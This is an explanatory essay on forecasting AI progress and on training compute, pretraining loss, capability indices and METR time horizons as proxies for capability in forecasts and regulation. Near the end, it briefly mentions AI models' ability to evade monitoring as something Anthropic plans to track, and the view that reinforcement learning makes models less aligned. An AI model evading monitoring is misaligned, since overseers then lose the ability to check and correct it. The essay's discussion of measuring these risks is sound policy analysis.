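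The watts comparison is also a little unfair, because scaling laws show that a given kind of network gets better with more computation, and nobody has found anything similar for wasted heat. This is a reason to study how real AI systems improve with compute, as the Direct Approach does, but not a reason to think that they will need as much compute as a brain.

### The record so far

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, relying largely on hardware trends, said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The second date has not yet passed. Yudkowsky, then a teenager, wrote in 1999 that 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself far beyond human level. In his 2021 essay he counts this mistaken forecast among the failures of forecasting from biology.

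Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2023, which he estimated was enough to match a human brain. Nvidia's $2,000 RTX 5090, released in 2025, performs about 1/200 as many operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Forecast | Median date | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2052 | Somebody can afford to train transformative AI |
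| Cotra, revised in 2022 | 2040 | Transformative AI |
| Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs | About 2090 | Somebody can afford to train transformative AI |
| Davidson, 2023 | About 2043 | AI can do all tasks in the economy |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach, 2023 | 2029 | Effective compute reaches the requirement |
| Davidson's model with 2025 data | 2030 | AI can do all tasks in the economy |

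None of these median dates has passed, so only the inputs can be checked. The blogger John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data in 2025. Astral Codex Ten reports that spending and hardware had grown at fairly close to the rates Cotra and Davidson expected, but algorithms had improved threefold a year instead of about 1.3-fold. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year based on Epoch AI's figures.

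Accounts of the annual growth they had assumed range from 2.5-fold to 3.6-fold. In Cotra's model, the number of operations had to grow by about twelve powers of ten, from 10²³ in 2020 to roughly 10³⁵. This takes 30 years at 2.5-fold growth a year, 22 years at 3.6-fold, and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. Crox got his date of 2030 by putting the newer figures into Davidson's model.

Part of the error arose because Cotra assumed slower progress than the AlexNet study had measured, though even that study's rate was well below threefold. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn had warned that the model made the forecast look more certain than it was by giving key rates single values instead of ranges.

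The superforecasters in the table took part in a tournament on existential risks. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their predictions for hardware prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model and left her requirement unchanged. This moved the model's median date about 40 years later. Effective compute has since grown faster than Cotra assumed, so the superforecasters' inputs made the model less accurate.

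Nobody has tested Cotra's estimate of the computing power that human-level AI requires, so Astral Codex Ten is too generous in concluding that Cotra got nearly everything right except algorithmic progress. Closing a gap of twelve powers of ten between 2020 and 2030 takes almost sixteenfold growth a year, and a gap of nine takes about eightfold. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, the date alone would not show whether Cotra's requirement was right or 1,000 times too high.

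The same uncertainty makes it hard to say which of Cotra's thresholds AI has passed. Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms improved threefold a year after 2020, this is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods, which is below her short-horizon estimate of 10³¹. If they improved sixfold a year, it is equivalent to about 4 × 10³¹, which is above her estimate. Both figures are well above her adjusted lifetime estimate, but AI has not yet had an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution.

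Capabilities in late 2026 make the later dates look too late, though they don't rule them out. In 2020, GPT-3 could write only short pieces of code. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on its tasks, which mostly involve software.

Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He expected progress to come sooner than Cotra's median, which looks right. But he suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Models have gone far beyond that, partly through larger training runs and partly through reinforcement learning, which he had not included. According to Astral Codex Ten, no change of method has been large enough to count as the new paradigm he predicted, though someone who considers reinforcement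 learning on language models a new paradigm could disagree.

### What forecasters use now

Many forecasters now extrapolate what AI can do instead of estimating how much compute it needs. The most popular measure is METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes this measure but notes that the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

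In METR's November figures, time horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. Starting from 27 hours, they would reach a working month of 167 hours in about nine and a half months and a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, reaching a working year would take about three years and seven months. This calculation uses no estimate of the brain's computing power or of training compute.

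Forecasting from time horizons still requires a guess at the threshold. The AI Futures team supposed that AI would begin to improve itself seriously at a time horizon somewhere between a few weeks and a few months, according to Astral Codex Ten. A person who can do any month-long programming task may be unable to run a hospital, and the same could be true of AI. An error in the threshold matters less than in Cotra's model, because a tenfold mistake in the time horizon shifts the forecast by one year at the current rate, while her anchors span 14 powers of ten even after adjustment.

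The measurements become unreliable as models improve. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it had to add longer ones.

Capability indices cover a wider range of tests. Epoch AI moved its index to a new statistical method in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. An index can show whether progress is speeding up, but its points have no natural meaning, so a forecaster has to decide which score would count as human level. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress may have been slower in other areas.

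Forecasters still cite compute as a reason to expect a trend to continue or slow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in training compute, spending, data and energy can probably continue until 2030. It lists loss of investor confidence, regulation, and shortages of chips or power among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, uses compute to question the tenfold rate. It attributes the rapid growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which started as a small share of training compute and could therefore grow much faster than the total. If it began at 1%, for example, a company could increase it about a hundredfold without a larger overall budget. Once it takes up most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR still measured roughly tenfold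 growth in November 2026.

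## Compute as a proxy for what a system can do

Time horizons come from direct tests of ability. Operations per second describe a system's hardware, and training compute describes how much computation was used to train it. Anyone who uses either to judge ability is using a proxy, a quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure.

The same value of a good proxy corresponds to about the same capability in different systems and years, and people can't easily change the value without changing the capability. A good proxy is also easy to measure, preferably before the system exists. The measures available earliest tend to correspond to capability least consistently.

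### Speed and ability

Moravec rated a person's speed at general calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second. By that rating a 1-MIPS VAX was over a million times as powerful as its operator, yet it couldn't hold a conversation or recognise a face. He rated the same person's brain at 100 million MIPS, which is misleading in the opposite direction, because a computer that fast could do a large bank's accounts in moments and a person can't.

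Moravec attributed the difference to specialisation. A universal computer may use ten or more times the resources of a machine built for one task, but its owner can reprogram it when the task changes. Brains are specialised for tasks such as seeing and moving, and are inefficient at arithmetic. A computer's ability likewise depends on its program, which a speed rating doesn't measure. MIPS is also a flawed measure of speed itself.

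### Export limits on fast computers

The US government nevertheless used speed for years to decide which computers companies could export freely. It rated them in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated the rating from the computer's design, without running a program. Operations on shorter numbers counted for less, so an 8-bit operation counted as 5/12 of a 64-bit one.

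From 1996, selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military customer in countries such as China and Russia required a licence. The limit for civilian customers there was 7,000. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under the controls, so Apple ran a television advertisement that showed it surrounded by tanks. The government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS by 2002. In 2006 it replaced the unit with one that counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits.

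Since 2022 the US has had separate export limits for AI chips, based on trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, and the original limit was 4,800. At first the limit applied only to chips that also had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast at arithmetic as its restricted A100 but had slower links.

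After the US tightened its export rules on AI chips in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with them. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers but about 20% more memory bandwidth, so it should generate text for a single user faster than the H100 does. Its peak rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it runs models, although it is a good guide to how well it trains them.

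### Training compute in law

Training compute is more closely related to ability, because a model gets its abilities from training. Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export limits on computers | Theoretical operations per second | 2,000 MTOPS in 1996, 190,000 by 2002 | Replaced in 2006 |
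| EU AI Act | Total training compute | 10²⁵ operations | Duties began in August 2025 |
| President Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 | Total training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Total training compute, including later fine-tuning | 10²⁶ operations | Took effect in January 2026 |

Under the EU's Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply these rules to models below the threshold. Biden's order required companies to report large training runs to the government. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about the safety of models above its threshold, and New York adopted a law with the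 same threshold in December 2025.

The main argument for these thresholds is that they can be applied before training, when nobody can yet test the model. A company has to reserve chips in advance, so it already knows roughly how many operations it will use. Large runs are also hard to hide. Doing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes tens of megawatts of electricity and about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak rate. A threshold also exempts universities and small companies from rules meant for the largest developers.

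The main argument against compute thresholds is that the relation between training compute and ability keeps changing. If better methods and data cut the compute needed sixfold a year, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take only about 3 × 10²⁴ two years later. The newer model would fall below even the EU's threshold. Lawmakers can lower a threshold to keep up, but it would then cover more and more models that nobody considers advanced.

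This is already a practical problem, because by Kaplan's figures most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the world's best, fall below California's threshold. Anthropic would still have duties under SB 53 if it had trained any model above the threshold, and a commenter on backslashN's post thought its largest models probably exceeded it.

backslashN was more worried about international agreements. One proposal, called Plan A, assumed that publishing better algorithms would be safe because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If 10²⁶ operations or fewer are enough for a leading model, inspectors would have to monitor much smaller clusters.

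Reinforcement learning further weakens the relation between compute and what a system can do. The EU and California both count its operations toward their thresholds, but a modest amount of reinforcement learning can improve a model far more than the same number of operations used for pretraining. Neither threshold includes the operations used to run the model afterwards.

### Inference compute

With more inference compute, a model can often solve harder problems by running for longer, and a company can run more copies of it. If a model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token and writes 50 tokens a second, each copy needs 10¹³ FLOP/s. The 29,000 H100s above could run about 290,000 copies, even at 10% of their peak rate.

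The calculation estimates how much work a company could get from a model, not the quality of that work. If a model can't do a task however long it runs, 290,000 copies may not be able to do it either. Inference compute is also hard to regulate in advance, because users choose how long the model runs and anyone with a copy can spread the work over several data centres. Reports of a reasoning model's capability score should therefore include how much inference compute it used.

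### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a shared measure based on pretraining loss. He argued that most methods built on top of a language model are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training the model to predict a very large body of text.

He described this process as training a compressor, which is equivalent. If a model gives the next token a probability of 50%, a good compression program needs one bit to store that token, and at 25% it needs two. OpenAI's loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 corresponds to 1.31 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to 1.10 bits. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of choices:

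perplexity = e^loss

At a loss of 0.91, the perplexity is about 2.5, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between 2.5 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.76, the perplexity is about 2.1.

Pachocki wanted laboratories to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. A laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, gives one example of such a milestone, better tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

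Loss has a clear advantage over training compute because it also reflects better algorithms and data. If a company halves the compute it needs to reach some loss, the compute counted toward a threshold falls by half, while the loss stays the same. Du (2024) found that language models of different sizes performed about equally well on a range of tasks when they had the same loss, provided they shared a design, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a body of training text. Kaplan agreed with Pachocki on this point, calling loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*).

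But Du found that performance on some tasks was no better than guessing until loss fell below a certain value, and warned that extrapolating from weaker models can't predict every new ability. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2. Nobody knows what those capabilities would be, or how much further the loss on OpenAI's test can fall.

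### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. He thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable, it is easy to game, and limiting it would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning.

The scores he used come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The table gives his figures as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, next to Epoch AI's own scores for the same models.

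| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores about 15 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores about 10 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

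Reinforcement learning explains most of this. OpenAI used it to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and Pachocki acknowledged that this reasoning doesn't lower the loss. GPT-4.5 was a larger model without that training. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed, but their score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152.

A defender of Pachocki could reply that a model's loss measures its potential. GPT-4.5 might well have beaten o3 if OpenAI had given it the same reinforcement learning, and a safety limit should perhaps depend on what a model could do after further training. But to set such a limit, laboratories would need to know how much that training can add.

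Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts each model's index score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

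Even that may be optimistic. Ivanov studied models released after reinforcement learning had become common, so his estimate leaves out the jump that came when companies first used it on a large scale. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in 11 months, a gain of about 20 points with almost no change in loss. At 6.9 points a year, the same gain would take around three years. A company that couldn't lower its loss would also have a strong reason to look for another method like reinforcement learning.

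### Comparing and gaming loss

Laboratories can't compare their published losses. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and some code is much more predictable than other code. They also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, and the negative logarithms of each model's probabilities add up to 180 for the whole file. If one company's tokenizer splits the file into 200 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.90. If the other company's tokenizer splits it into 160, its model's loss is 1.13.

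Running every model on the same text fixes the first problem, and dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes the second. Ivanov was able to do both because he could run the models himself. Comparing companies' secret models this way would require a trusted tester and text that none of the companies had used in training. Until then, Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the companies' curves. Even that comparison is rough, because loss has less room to fall on very predictable text.

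Gaming is harder to fix. Companies normally want good scores, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make their models look worse than they are. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, yet it could be as capable as any other model.

A small distortion would be enough. If a company changed its model to reserve 10% of the probability at every step for a meaningless token, this would multiply all the other probabilities by 0.9. The model's loss would rise by 0.105, from 0.76 to about 0.87, roughly the level of GPT-4.5. The model would still rank the real tokens in the same order, and the company could undo the change with one line of code. An inspector would easily catch this change, but choices about training data and the test's format could have similar effects without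 looking deliberate.

Kaplan worries that reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Mowshowitz agrees that more reinforcement learning tends to make models less aligned with what people want, but he thinks Kaplan takes Anthropic's alignment scores too literally. Kaplan himself called the scores only "suggestive evidence".

### Capability indices

A capability index avoids many of these problems because it starts from what models do. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind its index:

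expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope measures how sharply a test separates models near its level of difficulty. The tests ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML. With Epoch AI's scores, the formula predicts that o3 would beat GPT-4.5 by about 42 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 19 on WeirdML. The same difference in capability can therefore look large or small, depending on which test a company advertises.

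Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula assumes that every test has the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. If that's wrong, a rise from 100 to 110 may not be the same size as one from 140 to 150.

According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests, and makers of open models seem to do this more. A very good but specialised model can also get a low score. A single overall score also hides differences that matter to users. Lee shows this in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points above Claude Fable 5.1, but on software tests it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

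### Task-length tests

METR's time horizon is easier to understand, because it is a length of human working time, and it roughly agrees with the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with about a doubling of the time horizon. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's figure of 16.6 points a year for the best models, which corresponds to 3.3 doublings, or about a tenfold increase in the time horizon. METR found the same rate in November 2026. The agreement is reassuring, but both measures rely heavily on programming and other work that is easy to check, so they could share a bias.

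Long tasks are expensive to create because METR has to pay skilled people to do them. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Three extra successes on these long tasks would raise a model's success rate on them by almost 10 percentage points, so measurements of the best models are the least certain.

A time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which may be fine for a programmer who can check the result in a minute, but not for someone who needs a working payroll system. The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, where people have to work out what the customer wants, deal with colleagues and notice when the plan has changed.

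Neither measure is available before a model exists, which is a serious disadvantage for anyone deciding whether to allow a training run. Before training, a company can predict loss from smaller models and estimate training compute from its plans. It can also test a model partway through training, but by then it has spent much of the money.

### Choosing a measure

Training compute is the best available measure for deciding which companies to inspect before they train a model. A compute threshold can work well for this even if it predicts ability poorly, as long as officials lower it when methods improve and can add models that fall below it. Crossing the threshold should lead to tests of the finished model, because no one can tell from the operation count whether the model is dangerous.

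Pretraining loss is most useful inside a single company, where researchers can keep the test and tokenizer fixed. They can use it to check whether a new method helps and to predict how strong a larger model will be. Publishing the results also gives outsiders an early sign that pretraining has sped up. A legal limit on pretraining loss would need a shared test, inspectors and a separate limit on reinforcement learning.

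A capability index is better than either for comparing finished models or tracking the pace of progress. Testing whether AI can take over a particular kind of work requires tasks from that work, with the required reliability and cost. Kaplan's proposal combines several measures. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

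Operations per second remain useful for planning hardware. A company can use them to estimate how long a training run will take and how many copies of a model it can run, as long as it also checks memory and bandwidth.
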